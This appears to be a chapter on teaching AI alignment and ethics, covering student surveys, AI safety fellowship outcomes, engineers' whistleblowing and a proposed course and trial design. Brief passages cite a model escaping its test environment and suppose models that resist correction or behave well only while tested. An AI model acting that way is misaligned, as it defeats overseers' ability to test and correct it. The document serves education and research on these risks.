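Students may also worry about a risk when someone names it but give it less weight when judging a real product. For *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) surveyed 139 people, mostly graduate students in computer science and data science at one American university. Respondents rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They also read descriptions of ten AI applications, with no risks mentioned, and rated how risky each application was and how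 willing they would be to adopt it.

| Risk | Concern when named | Application | Perceived risk of the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3.98 | Smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits | 3.14 |
| Psychological effects | 3.63 | Assistant that manages tasks and routines | 2.38 |
| Social inequality | 3.55 | Learning platform that adapts to each student | 2.43 |
| Autonomous weapons | 3.81 | Drones that respond to threats automatically | 3.45 |
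| Bias | 3.37 | Job platform that ranks applicants | 3.10 |

The average was 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the applications. The paper also gives 3.10 for the applications, but 2.98 matches the ten individual averages. The gap was statistically significant for nine of the ten applications, with bias in hiring the exception. Students in computing and data science were more concerned about the named risks than students in other subjects. Their risk ratings for the applications were not detectably higher, and they were more willing to adopt them.

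Yu and colleagues conclude that students in AI-related subjects know about the risks but underappreciate them in practice, perhaps because familiarity makes people feel in control. That is plausible, but the students' ratings of general risks and of specific applications measure different things. "Privacy" covers everything from a leaked password to mass government surveillance, while a smart-home assistant is one product with obvious benefits, so a student could sensibly worry more about privacy in general than about that product. Since nobody knows the correct rating for any of the applications, a lower rating does not prove that the student missed something.

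The survey also took place at a single point in time, so it can't show what effect any course had. Yu and colleagues recommend that teachers have students look for unlabelled risks in realistic cases. This is good advice even if the gap in the survey is partly an artefact, because the faults graduates meet at work won't be labelled either.

### Where graduates end up

Fellowships usually report how many of their alumni now work in AI safety. Job outcomes are harder to inflate than course ratings, and researchers can often check them on public profiles. But Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up with rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results.

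| Programme | People followed | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Not stated | 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months |
| LASR Labs | Not stated | 90% of alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security |
| Talos Fellowship | 83 alumni | 70% placed |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 alumni, 46% of those eligible | 78% work on alignment |
| ARENA, 2026 | 26 finishers, on the last day | Six had full-time jobs in the field lined up |
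| AI Safety Camp | 101 participants, through their publications | 8% plausibly changed career path |

The figures aren't comparable, because the programmes define success differently and follow people for different lengths of time. BlueDot Impact does not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it counted. According to Thomas-Walters, the LASR figure appears only in recruitment posts and the Talos figure only in an appeal for donations. Kairos, which supports student AI safety groups, raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

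The 78 percent from MATS includes 49 percent who had a job or internship in alignment and 29 percent who did research independently. Only 72 of about 157 alumni answered the survey, so roughly 56 people were known to be working on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the others were, to 90 percent, if all of them were. People with good news are more likely to reply, so 78 percent may be too high. In its analysis of a later survey of 123 alumni, MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

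Six of ARENA's 26 participants had jobs, but all six had received their offers before it began, so the programme cannot have caused them. Eight participants had already worked or done research in AI safety. ARENA reports both facts, but the job figure alone would mislead readers about the programme's effect.

The most careful estimate concerns AI Safety Camp, where teams work briefly on a research project with a mentor. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024). Of 24 people who answered a survey, 17 worked on AI safety or had a side project in it, a raw share of 71 percent.

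The researchers then looked up the publications of 101 participants in three online camps. Twenty-one had published on AI only after the camp, not counting the camp project. After setting aside people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, they judged that eight had plausibly changed direction. They estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camps, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each such researcher.

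This estimate still has weaknesses. Two of Arb Research's directors had attended the camp, a search for publications misses people who went into engineering or policy, and the researchers had to guess what each person would have done without the camp. Even so, the programme can truthfully report 71 percent or 8 percent, depending on whether it counts every attendee in the field or only those it may have brought there.

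### Fellows and the applicants who just missed

Thomas-Walters proposes a better way to estimate what people would have done without a programme. Most programmes score their applicants and reject many of them. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so a sharp difference between their later careers is probably an effect of the programme. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. Researchers could look up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, without relying on survey responses, though programmes would need a legal basis to reuse their application data.

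In an invented example, a fellowship admits 60 people and narrowly rejects another 60. Two years later, 42 of the fellows (70 percent) and 30 of the rejected applicants (50 percent) work in AI safety. Because the two groups were very similar, the best estimate of the fellowship's effect is 70 − 50 = 20 percentage points, or 12 of the 60 fellows. The organisers could truthfully advertise the 70 percent figure, but it includes 30 fellows who would probably have entered the field anyway.

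Even this estimate is uncertain. With groups of 60, the plausible range from chance alone is about 3 to 37 points, so small programmes would have to pool their data to learn much. The fellows may also have been slightly better or keener than the people they were chosen over, which would explain part of the gap.

Evidence from MATS (2026) suggests that selection is noisy enough for the comparison to work. In three rounds, application data explained 8 to 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted admission but not these ratings. However, mentors rated only admitted applicants, so this does not show that rejected applicants would have done as well.

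Some rejected applicants also apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 percent of applicants for summer 2026 said they had applied before. Suppose ten of the 60 rejected people in the example won a place the following year. The 20-point gap would then understate the training's effect, because some of the comparison group would have had it too. If the fellowship worked equally well for everyone, its effect would be about 24 points (20 divided by 5/6).

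Competition for jobs could instead make the gap overstate how many people the fellowship adds to the field. In the example, 72 of the 120 people ended up in the field. If there were only 72 jobs for them, each group might have taken 36 without the fellowship. The fellowship would have shifted six jobs from one group to the other, producing the 20-point gap without adding anyone to the field. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors and experienced managers. If junior researchers are plentiful, many fellows may be taking jobs that someone equally good would have filled.

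Finally, none of these comparisons would show whether fellows who get jobs in AI safety do good work. For example, they would not show whether a fellow can tell a real warning sign from noise, or would raise it with a manager.

### Selection, connections and speed

These programmes may mainly find people who are already convinced and introduce them to employers. The 2024 survey of MATS alumni provides some support for this view, since 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that committed would probably have looked for another way in. ARENA deliberately selects applicants who seem likely to pursue AI safety. On its *Technical AI Safety* course page, BlueDot Impact says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course", which includes introductions to hiring managers.

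When alumni in the later MATS survey explained how the fellowship had helped them, the most common answer was greater research or technical skill, named by 32 people. A stronger résumé was named by 30, professional connections by 24 and a reference from their mentor by 21. Connections and credentials together came up more than twice as often as skill, though some people may have given several answers.

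Selecting and connecting people is still useful. An employer who trusts a fellowship's selection of fellows spends less time searching, and a fellow who meets a good collaborator may do better research. In the 2024 survey, 63 percent of MATS alumni had met a research collaborator through the programme. But these benefits come from a hiring network, so a course that copied only the syllabus should not be expected to produce the same results.

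Ryan Kidd of MATS, in a comment on Thomas-Walters' article, replies that the fellowship's main goal is to speed up careers, whether or not people would have reached the field eventually. In the invented example, if the rejected applicants reached 70 percent a year after the fellows did, a survey at that point would find no difference between the groups. But if each of the 42 fellows in the field had started a year earlier, the programme would have produced 42 extra years of work. That gain matters more to people who expect highly capable AI within a few years.

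The evidence that fellowships speed up participants' careers is still weak. In the MATS survey, 10 percent of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 percent said by one to six months. Researchers could test this by comparing how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field.

Kidd objects to randomising admissions because mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and even a slightly weaker group could waste their time. Thomas-Walters answers that a study of past applicants would not change who gets in. An applicant assessor at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, agrees that the last person admitted is much like the first person rejected, but expects the top three participants in a group of 15 to have more impact than all the others combined. A comparison at the cutoff would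 miss any effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither side has data to settle this, but ML4Good says it aims to publish a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants for its next round.

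## From the classroom to the workplace

Most evaluators have asked students to form a view, write an essay or choose a lunch, none of which puts a salary at risk. An employee who raises a problem at work may lose a promotion, a reference or the job.

### Decisions with a code of ethics to hand

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code changes decisions among 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical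 standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM code, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text.

Participants then read 11 situations, most drawn from dilemmas that programmers posted on an online forum. For each one they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers counted only students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the company's background page.

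This is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. The comparison group had also just heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what a code adds to a general reminder. It was also too small to reliably detect gaps of less than about 27 percentage points among the professionals. In the situation about a duty to report, 71 percent of those with the code and 59 percent of those without it chose the same action, a gap that could be due to chance or a useful effect. The experiment also measured only what participants said they would do.

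The experiment repeated the design of a 1998 study of business students, which had also found no effect. But several other studies outside software found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that the codes are at fault because they give too little guidance to an engineer who is unsure what to do.

A real case seemed to have more influence. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an inspection. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write such software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students had agreed, as had 42 of the 105 professionals. Only one professional mentioned the scandal. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers connect their own decisions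 with notorious ones. However, the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already be more careful. The professionals may also have been more realistic than the students about what they would do if an employer asked.

### Scientists' conduct after training

Research ethics training has a longer record in the workplace, and some of that record is discouraging. *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research...* (Anderson et al., 2007) analysed a 2002 survey of American scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. The 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career scientists who replied reported their training and mentoring, and whether they had engaged in any of eight kinds of problematic behaviour.

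Early-career scientists who had received ethics training were more likely to report problems with how they handled data. But mid-career scientists who had taken separate ethics training and also learned about ethics in other teaching were less likely to break policies, misuse funds or cut corners.

The results for mentoring were also mixed. Early-career scientists whose mentors had discussed ethics, research or personal matters with them were less likely to report problems, while those whose mentors had advised them on finances and professional survival were more likely to. Mentors who give survival advice may pass on shortcuts, but scientists already under pressure may also be more likely to ask for that advice.

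Lab Online's headline, *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007), overstates the evidence. The survey ran once and relied on self-report, so trained scientists may have been better at recognising their own lapses and more willing to admit them. Laboratories with problems may also have sent more people for training. With eight kinds of behaviour and several kinds of training, a few links would appear by chance. In the article, Melissa Anderson, who led the research, concludes only that instruction makes people familiar with policies but has little effect on their attitudes or later conduct. After almost two decades of compulsory training in the United States, *Reproducibility and rigor in rheumatology research* also describes the effect of this training on behaviour as inconsistent and limited.

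Junior scientists may learn more from watching their seniors than from training. In the focus groups in *Stakeholders' perspectives on research integrity training practices*, one researcher asked why junior staff should not do what their supervisors do, and participants wanted institutions to train supervisors too. To apply her training in a careless laboratory, a junior scientist has to contradict the person who will write her references, whereas a mid-career scientist often runs the laboratory. This difference in power might explain why training was associated with better conduct only among mid-career scientists, though the survey did not test this.

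### Professors of ethics

Clancy and Gammon's point that ethicists do not behave better than other people rests largely on the work of Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compares ethics professors with other professors on 18 measures, including voting, answering students' emails, paying conference fees and giving blood. Fifteen showed no statistically significant difference. Results on the two measures of charitable giving depended on the comparison group. Ethicists looked worse on the last measure, unreturned library books. Among books on loan from leading libraries, 8.5 percent of ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 percent of other philosophy books.

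Small differences might not have shown up in the individual studies, so Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of them. Ethicists fell short of the standard in 20.8 percent of about 8,500 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1 percent of about 9,600. The difference plausibly lies between 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour and 0.8 points against them.

Ethicists hold stricter moral views than other professors. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, report that 89 percent of ethicists thought it good to give a tenth of one's income to charity, compared with 73 percent of professors outside philosophy. Yet the two groups reported giving about the same share of their income. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt cites this research to support his view that people mostly act on intuition and find reasons afterwards.

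Rust and Schwitzgebel think the results fit Haidt's view but can be explained without it. Ethicists can study only a few practical questions closely, and their behaviour may improve only on those. At philosophy conferences, 3 percent of people at sessions on environmental ethics left rubbish behind, compared with 12 percent at other sessions. Only 67 people attended the environmental sessions, so this is weak evidence at most, but it is consistent with the meat trials, in which a class on one topic changed one habit.

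The comparison also reveals little about the effect of teaching because it has no untaught group. The other philosophers had probably studied some ethics, and the other professors were highly educated. Ethicists also chose their field, and some may have done so because they found moral questions unusually hard, in which case they might have behaved worse without it. Most of the measures concern everyday courtesy and duty. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that they did not examine whether ethicists are better at resisting false ideology and authority, which is closer to what a worried employee has to do. The research is good evidence against the idea that skill in moral argument by itself improves everyday conduct, but weak evidence about a course that prepares people for a particular decision.

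### Job applications and placements

Computing students may first have to give something up for their principles when they look for work. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, 2026) surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from universities that teach ethics in some form. When respondents ranked six considerations in a job, pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01.

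The survey then looked for conflicts between students' worries and their applications. If a student worried about military uses of technology had applied to a company with military contracts, for example, the survey described those contracts and asked whether this changed anything. Only 55 percent of students with such conflicts said they were now less likely to apply. Others said that they needed any job they could get, that somebody else would do the work, or that a famous name on a résumé was worth it.

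The survey had no comparison group, so ethics might have ranked just as low, or lower, without the teaching. A student can also rank ethics last and still refuse to work for a few employers. A more useful finding is that 22 percent of final-year students and recent graduates were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1 percent thought that people in their field typically felt this way. Some may have exaggerated their own concern, but anyone who wrongly believes that colleagues do not care has one more reason to stay quiet.

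Students on placements see how an employer handles such problems, and they draw different lessons. For *Encountering Engineering Ethics in the Workplace*, Kim, Howland and Jesiek (2021) interviewed 33 fourth-year engineering students, 26 of whom described a work experience that had taught them something about ethics. One student, called Benson in the paper, heard managers press engineers to lower their estimates of risk because safety measures cost too much. His supervisor told him only that cost and risk were hard to balance. Benson concluded that nobody fully follows the engineers' code of ethics, and called it "not real" and "an ideal."

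Another student, Phineas, worked for a car-parts supplier whose staff told a customer that they were making a pedal stronger without mentioning that it had been failing. At first she kept quiet. By her third period at the company, her colleagues respected her more, and she repeatedly told the project engineers that the customer needed to know. Nobody was angry with her, because they all knew someone had to tell the customer and nobody wanted to do it.

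Kim and colleagues chose these cases for their detail, so they may not be typical. They also cite an earlier study in which seven of 15 students linked a placement to learning about social responsibility, but only four said it had broadened their views. Toronto students reported that ethics modules had helped them on placements, but some medical students' moral reasoning stalled, which suggests that workplace training can also hinder moral development. Benson and Phineas both noticed a problem, but what they learned from it depended partly on how their seniors responded, which universities don't control.

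### What stops engineers who object

Many working developers have concerns of this kind. In a survey of 421 developers reported in IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied what happens after engineers have such concerns, using survey answers from 115 software engineers on six continents and interviews with 21 of them. Participants volunteered, and the researchers recruited some of them through ethics discussion channels, so the study can describe the obstacles engineers face but not measure how common they are.

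Often the engineer lacked the authority to fix the problem. One had to write software that rounded down the map coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some owners certain kinds of insurance. He proposed flagging borderline properties for a further check. The client said she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. Another engineer objected to an app that tracked employees on their personal phones and suggested turning off the tracking when employees were away from the work site. His manager agreed about the privacy problem but refused to pay for the change.

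Others kept quiet because they feared losing their jobs. Engineers mentioned dependants, medical conditions and visas that would force them to leave the country if they did not quickly find other work. One man in the aid sector raised a concern while on a contract that protected him from dismissal, and his director told him his career in the sector was more or less over. Those who acted more freely often had savings or parents who could help, and one had inherited money from a life insurance policy.

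Some firms also had no channel for complaints, and at some, senior staff called ethics discussions a waste of time. Others made it easier to object, including one company that let anyone decline to work on military projects. But an engineer at a payday lender saw no way to raise his concern, because he objected to the whole business and would have been asking the founders to close it.

Objections sometimes succeeded. An engineer who reported a possible fault in construction crane software got a full investigation because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. A researcher who feared misuse of facial identification persuaded his managers to build a less intrusive tool by arguing that they lacked the staff for the original plan. In a hospital project, an engineer said the company would have to fire him before he would rush out an update that put patients at risk, and the managers reconsidered.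 In the first two cases, acting on the concern also suited the employer.

Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot issues is not enough, and that courses should also cover negotiation, legal remedies and collective action by employees. They cite a review of 115 technology ethics courses, which found that fewer than a quarter dealt with the economic forces behind such decisions. Their advice follows from the interviews, but they did not test whether such a course would help anyone speak up.

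### Warnings and legal protection at AI companies

Well-known examples of the same conflict come from AI companies. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes how the researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 while trying to publish a paper on the harms of increasingly large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. Microsoft later laid off one of its AI ethics teams, saying it had moved people in that role into its product teams.

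Several OpenAI employees resigned in 2024 and then criticised the company. Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling highly capable AI, wrote when he resigned that safety had taken second place to products. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company after he left, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

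In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the most powerful models. These companies may not forbid or punish reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the employee. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a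 catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

This means that a trained employee on a safety team does not have to prove a crime, a confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop her from making a protected report, and she knows where to make the report. Training could also help her meet the legal standard, which requires her to explain why the evidence points to a specific danger rather than just express a general worry.

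However, the protection does not cover a warning to the press, an open letter, or employees whose work has nothing to do with safety incidents. It probably would not help the student engineer on a placement. Her company may only adapt a model that somebody else trained, and leaked account details are a serious harm but not a catastrophe on the scale the law requires. An older California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, and it might cover her if the leak breaches privacy rules. Even then, she might have to go to court to enforce her rights, and it would be hard to prove that a lukewarm reference was retaliation.

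### Trained people and the institutions around them

This evidence can be read to mean that teaching individuals matters much less than the institutions they join. Knowing the code of ethics did not change decisions, mentors had both good and bad effects, and engineers who behaved as a teacher would hope still lost the argument. When one engineer in Widder and colleagues' survey turned down a contract, the company hired someone else, and he wondered whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly.

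The opposing view is that institutions depend on people who can notice a problem and argue about it, because a reporting channel goes unused if nobody recognises anything to report. The engineer who reported the crane fault needed a receptive company, but the company also needed someone to notice the fault and report it. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they had some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they made. Clancy and Gammon likewise point to research suggesting that much unethical conduct comes from failing to see a choice as an ethical one.

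An invented example shows how the effect of a course can depend on whether employees have a reporting channel they trust. Suppose 100 employees each work on a system with a hidden fault. Twenty notice the fault, and one in ten of those reports it, which makes two reports. A course that doubled the number who notice would raise this to four. A trusted channel that persuaded half of those who notice to report would raise it to ten without the course and 20 with it. The course therefore adds two reports without the channel and ten with it.

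The most useful intervention therefore depends on where the process fails. At Volkswagen, according to McNamara and colleagues, engineers objected to management but did not take their concerns to the authorities. They had already noticed the problem and reasoned about it, so another ethics lesson would probably have added little, while a protected way to report to a regulator might have helped. Safety teams at AI companies now have this protection in California, and their members need the technical judgement to know when to use it.

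## Designing and testing AI alignment teaching for two audiences

Safety team employees and the general public need different courses. An employee on a safety team has to spot a fault and know how to report it. Most people will never be in that position, but they will use AI systems, read claims about them and vote on rules for them.

### Four sessions for general students

A course for general students could have four weekly sessions of about 75 minutes, with around 20 students in each group. Most of the time should go to discussion, because ethics courses with a lot of student interaction had much larger average effects than those with hardly any. The course length is a judgement based on the public course in Cyprus, where lack of time was the usual reason people gave for dropping out. Nobody has compared a four-session course with a longer one.

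The first session would cover how developers train a language model, then examine one documented incident, such as the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. Students would separate what investigators recorded from what commentators inferred. Focus group participants found catastrophe less far-fetched after hearing about that incident, and beliefs that rest on checkable facts seem to last longer. Vivid stories can mislead, so the class should also examine a case in which early reports overstated what a model had done.

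In the second session, students would take the case for existential risk apart.

| Step in the argument | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will build AI that outperforms people at most tasks | Progress may stall when data, power or money runs short | Earlier predictions of a stall have failed |
| Training may not give these systems the aims their designers intended | Language models learn from human writing, so they interpret human wishes well | A system can understand what people want without pursuing it |
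| A system with the wrong aims would resist correction | This describes a machine with one fixed goal, which current models may not have | Developers train models to finish long tasks alone, which rewards persistence |
| People would not stop it in time | Weaker systems will fail first and give warning | A model may behave well only while someone is testing it |

Objections need answers, because unanswered ones seemed to lower people's estimates of the risk in the first AI Impacts poll. But a class that stopped at the answers in the last column would always end with the case for risk. Students should continue the debate, for example by asking whether researchers could catch a deceptive model by examining its inner workings.

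Each student then writes a probability for every step, assuming the earlier steps hold, and multiplies them. One student might write 80, 40, 50 and 30 percent, for a product of about 5 percent. Another might agree on the first and third steps but write 70 and 60 percent for the others, for a product of about 17 percent. They can see that they disagree about training and warning signs, not about how powerful AI will become. The product leaves out other routes to catastrophe, and long chains tend to produce small numbers because few people write 99 percent for any step. Students should therefore also give an overall estimate and explain any gap. This exercise is based on judgement alone.

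In the third session, students would practise judging claims. They might assess a headline, a company's statement that its model passed a safety test, an expert's probability of extinction and a chatbot's answer with references. They would say what evidence each claim needs, then check the original source. The practice should use examples students haven't seen, because people whom an AI had persuaded to reject false claims became no better at judging new ones. Students would also forecast ten events whose outcomes will be known within months, such as whether a named company will publish a safety report with its next model.

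The last session would cover what a user or citizen can do. It would start with small habits, such as checking a chatbot's references before relying on them, because the meat trials suggest that one class can shift an easy choice that people face often. Students would then work out what a proposed AI law would change, since the French climate workshop raised support for policies mostly among students who came to think the policies would work. Students who wanted to write to a politician for or against the law could do so in class.

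Researchers found that the effects of conversations with persuasive chatbots fade. A short reminder three months later, when the forecasts resolve, might slow such fading, but nobody has tested this.

### Modules for future practitioners

Future practitioners can learn about alignment in the technical courses they already take. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), which describes Harvard's pilot of short ethics modules in computing courses, reports that lecturers found the extra burden modest. The evidence that such modules work is weaker, and Kopec and colleagues call their evaluation "merely an early step". Four modules of two class periods each would be a reasonable start, because students at Toronto gained little interest or confidence from additional modules.

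Each module would hide a problem in an ordinary assignment.

| Course | Assignment | Problem nobody mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Improve a model that sorts hospital referrals by urgency | The model relies on a form number that happened to track urgency in the training data |
| Software engineering | Add a feature to a customer-service agent | The agent can issue refunds without a limit or a record |
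| Artificial intelligence | Summarise a safety test for a release decision | The model behaves worse when someone rewords the prompts |
| Final-year project | Review another team's plan | The team lets its model grade its own safety |

Assignments should hide the fault because students in the survey by Yu and colleagues rated named risks higher than applications described without any risks. Some assignments should contain no fault, or students will learn to expect one every time and report everything.

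After handing in the assignment, students would review it using a set method, as trainees did on the Oklahoma course. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) provides one for AI researchers and engineers. Trainees identify a concern, work out which standard ethics requirements it affects, choose technical or organisational measures to address it, then reason about conflicts between requirements that they cannot fully resolve. In the referral example, removing the form number might make the model less accurate for some patients, so the team would have to decide how much accuracy to give up and who should approve the change.

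The framework comes with an ethics checklist, exercises and trainer guides, which would save a department much of the preparation. Students should first predict how many of the faults they will find, then search without the checklist before using it, because it shows them what to look for. Comparing the prediction with the result may guard against the overconfidence that some researchers suspect ethics courses produce, but this is a guess based on the Oklahoma trainees' predictions about themselves.

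In the final module, students would practise raising a concern. The student engineer who found the leaking customer-service model would present her evidence from the logs to a manager, played by a lecturer or a visiting engineer. She would explain how she ruled out a fluke, then ask for something specific, such as a two-day delay while a colleague repeats the test. The manager would reply that all models do this. In a second round, the manager would refuse outright, and she would have to decide whether to go to someone more senior, use a reporting channel or stop. The class would then look at which of those choices the law protects.

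Engineers who won such arguments had often shown that acting was also in the employer's interest, so students should practise making that case. The evidence for this kind of practice is weak and comes mainly from one before-and-after survey of engineering students. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a cheaper version in which three people and three AI agents discuss ethical problems together. The study also relies on surveys taken before and straight after the session, and the gains it reports may partly reflect the novelty of talking to the agents. It is not known whether either kind of practice makes people speak up at work.

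### Teaching and advocacy

A course that hopes to change what people do can turn into a campaign. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson openly campaigns for a mass movement for safe AI, and he counts a pilot with 100 people as a success because it raised their concern and their support for regulation. Adults can walk away from a campaigner, but students in a compulsory course can't, and their lecturer also grades them.

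Raising concern is also the wrong goal for some students. *High school EA outreach* reports on teaching school pupils ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many pupils thought human extinction was much more likely than experts on existential risk do, and the organisers suspected that the discussion had reassured the pupils. A teacher could reasonably be pleased with that result, even though a campaign to raise concern would count it as a failure.

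Whether a lecturer should present AI risk as an open question depends on the claim. Investigators have documented models behaving badly in tests, and a lecturer can teach that as fact, as a climate lecturer does with global warming. The probability of extinction should be taught as uncertain because experts disagree widely about it, although a lecturer who thinks the danger is grave may reasonably worry that a detached survey of both sides might leave students thinking extinction is just a debating topic. How much to give up to avoid a 5 percent risk is partly a question of values, and two people who accept that figure can reasonably disagree about whether to halt AI development.

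A lecturer can fairly say that an objection is weak and explain why, but a student who argues well that the risk is tiny should get the same mark as one who argues equally well that it is large. Before the course begins, a sceptic and a worried researcher should both review the materials. This matters for practitioners too, since one student on Harvard's AI safety course complained that it treated industry research as beyond question.

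Lecturers also have to decide whether to reveal their own view. At Riverside, a teaching assistant's stated diet seemed to influence what students pledged, though not what they bought. A lecturer could wait until students have written down their own estimates, then give a view and the reasons for it. This is a compromise between being honest and not pressuring students, and some teachers will prefer to say nothing.

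### What a trial would measure

Either course should be tested by randomly assigning whole class sections to study alignment or another topic. Classmates share notes and talk, so if half of one section studied alignment, the other half would learn some of it too. The protocol for *Enhancing professional communication training in higher education through artificial intelligence(AI)-integrated exercises* gives this reason for randomising classes.

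The comparison topic has to be as demanding as AI alignment. General students could study antibiotic resistance, which also involves an uncertain threat and things individuals can do, while practitioners could study the energy use of software. *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education* (Chi et al., 2026) reports a trial of AI tutoring tools at two American universities. To deal with differences between teachers, the trial gives each instructor who teaches several sections some in each group. Students should enrol and take the first test before they learn which topic their section will get.

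The main outcome would be how well students spot problems without prompting. For example, they could review ten short project descriptions, three of which contain a serious fault. The score should be the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so that students can't do well by being suspicious of everything. A student who flags all three faulty projects and six of the seven sound ones would score 100 − 86 = 14, while one who flags two faulty projects and no sound ones would score 67 − 0 = 67. The instructions should ask only for a general review, because mentioning safety would tip students off, a risk that Foster-Hanson and colleagues raise about existing tests.

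Two markers should grade each answer for the second outcome, quality of reasons, without knowing which topic the student took. They should practise together first, because the markers in the Colorado machine learning course often disagreed about comments on fairness. Students should write under supervision, without a chatbot.

Teachers can score forecasts against events with the Brier score, a common measure that squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A student who gave 80 percent to something that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while one who gave it 10 percent scores 0.81. Each student should answer about 20 questions, since anyone can be lucky on one. A good score shows skill on questions about the next year, but it is only weak evidence that the student's estimate of extinction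 risk is accurate.

The fourth outcome is whether students will spend time on a check when they could use that time to earn marks. In a graded project, practitioners could have a fixed number of hours and the option of spending some on a safety check that earns no marks. General students could take a timed test in which checking a chatbot's answer leaves less time for other questions. The researchers would record who does the check, then adjust the grades so that nobody loses marks for it. They should also ask students how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, but should not count a change in either direction as success.

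Students would take the tests before the course, just after it, and three and twelve months later. Getting them to answer the later tests would be hard, because four-fifths of the San José climate graduates and of the French workshop students did not answer theirs. The trial in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) put its delayed test on the final exam of a compulsory computing course, as an extra-credit question that students answered on paper about six weeks after the lesson. An alignment trial could use exams in later compulsory courses in the same way. University records would also help, because students don't have to reply to anything. Chuan et al. (2026), in *Adapting to AI*, plan to link what they tell students about jobs and AI to the courses and majors those students then choose.

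### How many sections a trial needs

The size of the trial depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, and 0.2 is a sensible target because the meat classes and the French workshop had effects of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026), comparisons of two active courses often find differences of only 0.1 to 0.3.

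A rule of thumb from *Sixteen S-squared Over D-squared* (Lehr, 1992) is that the number of students needed per group is 16 divided by the square of the effect size. This gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. For an effect of 0.2, that is 16 / 0.04 = 400 students per group. The 16 is rounded up from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, which gives 392.

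That figure assumes that students are independent of one another, but students in the same section share a teacher and a discussion, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 independent students would. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* corrects for this by multiplying the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of students in a section and ρ is the within-section correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between sections. With 20 students per section and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group then needs 392 × 1.95, or about 765 students, in 39 sections.

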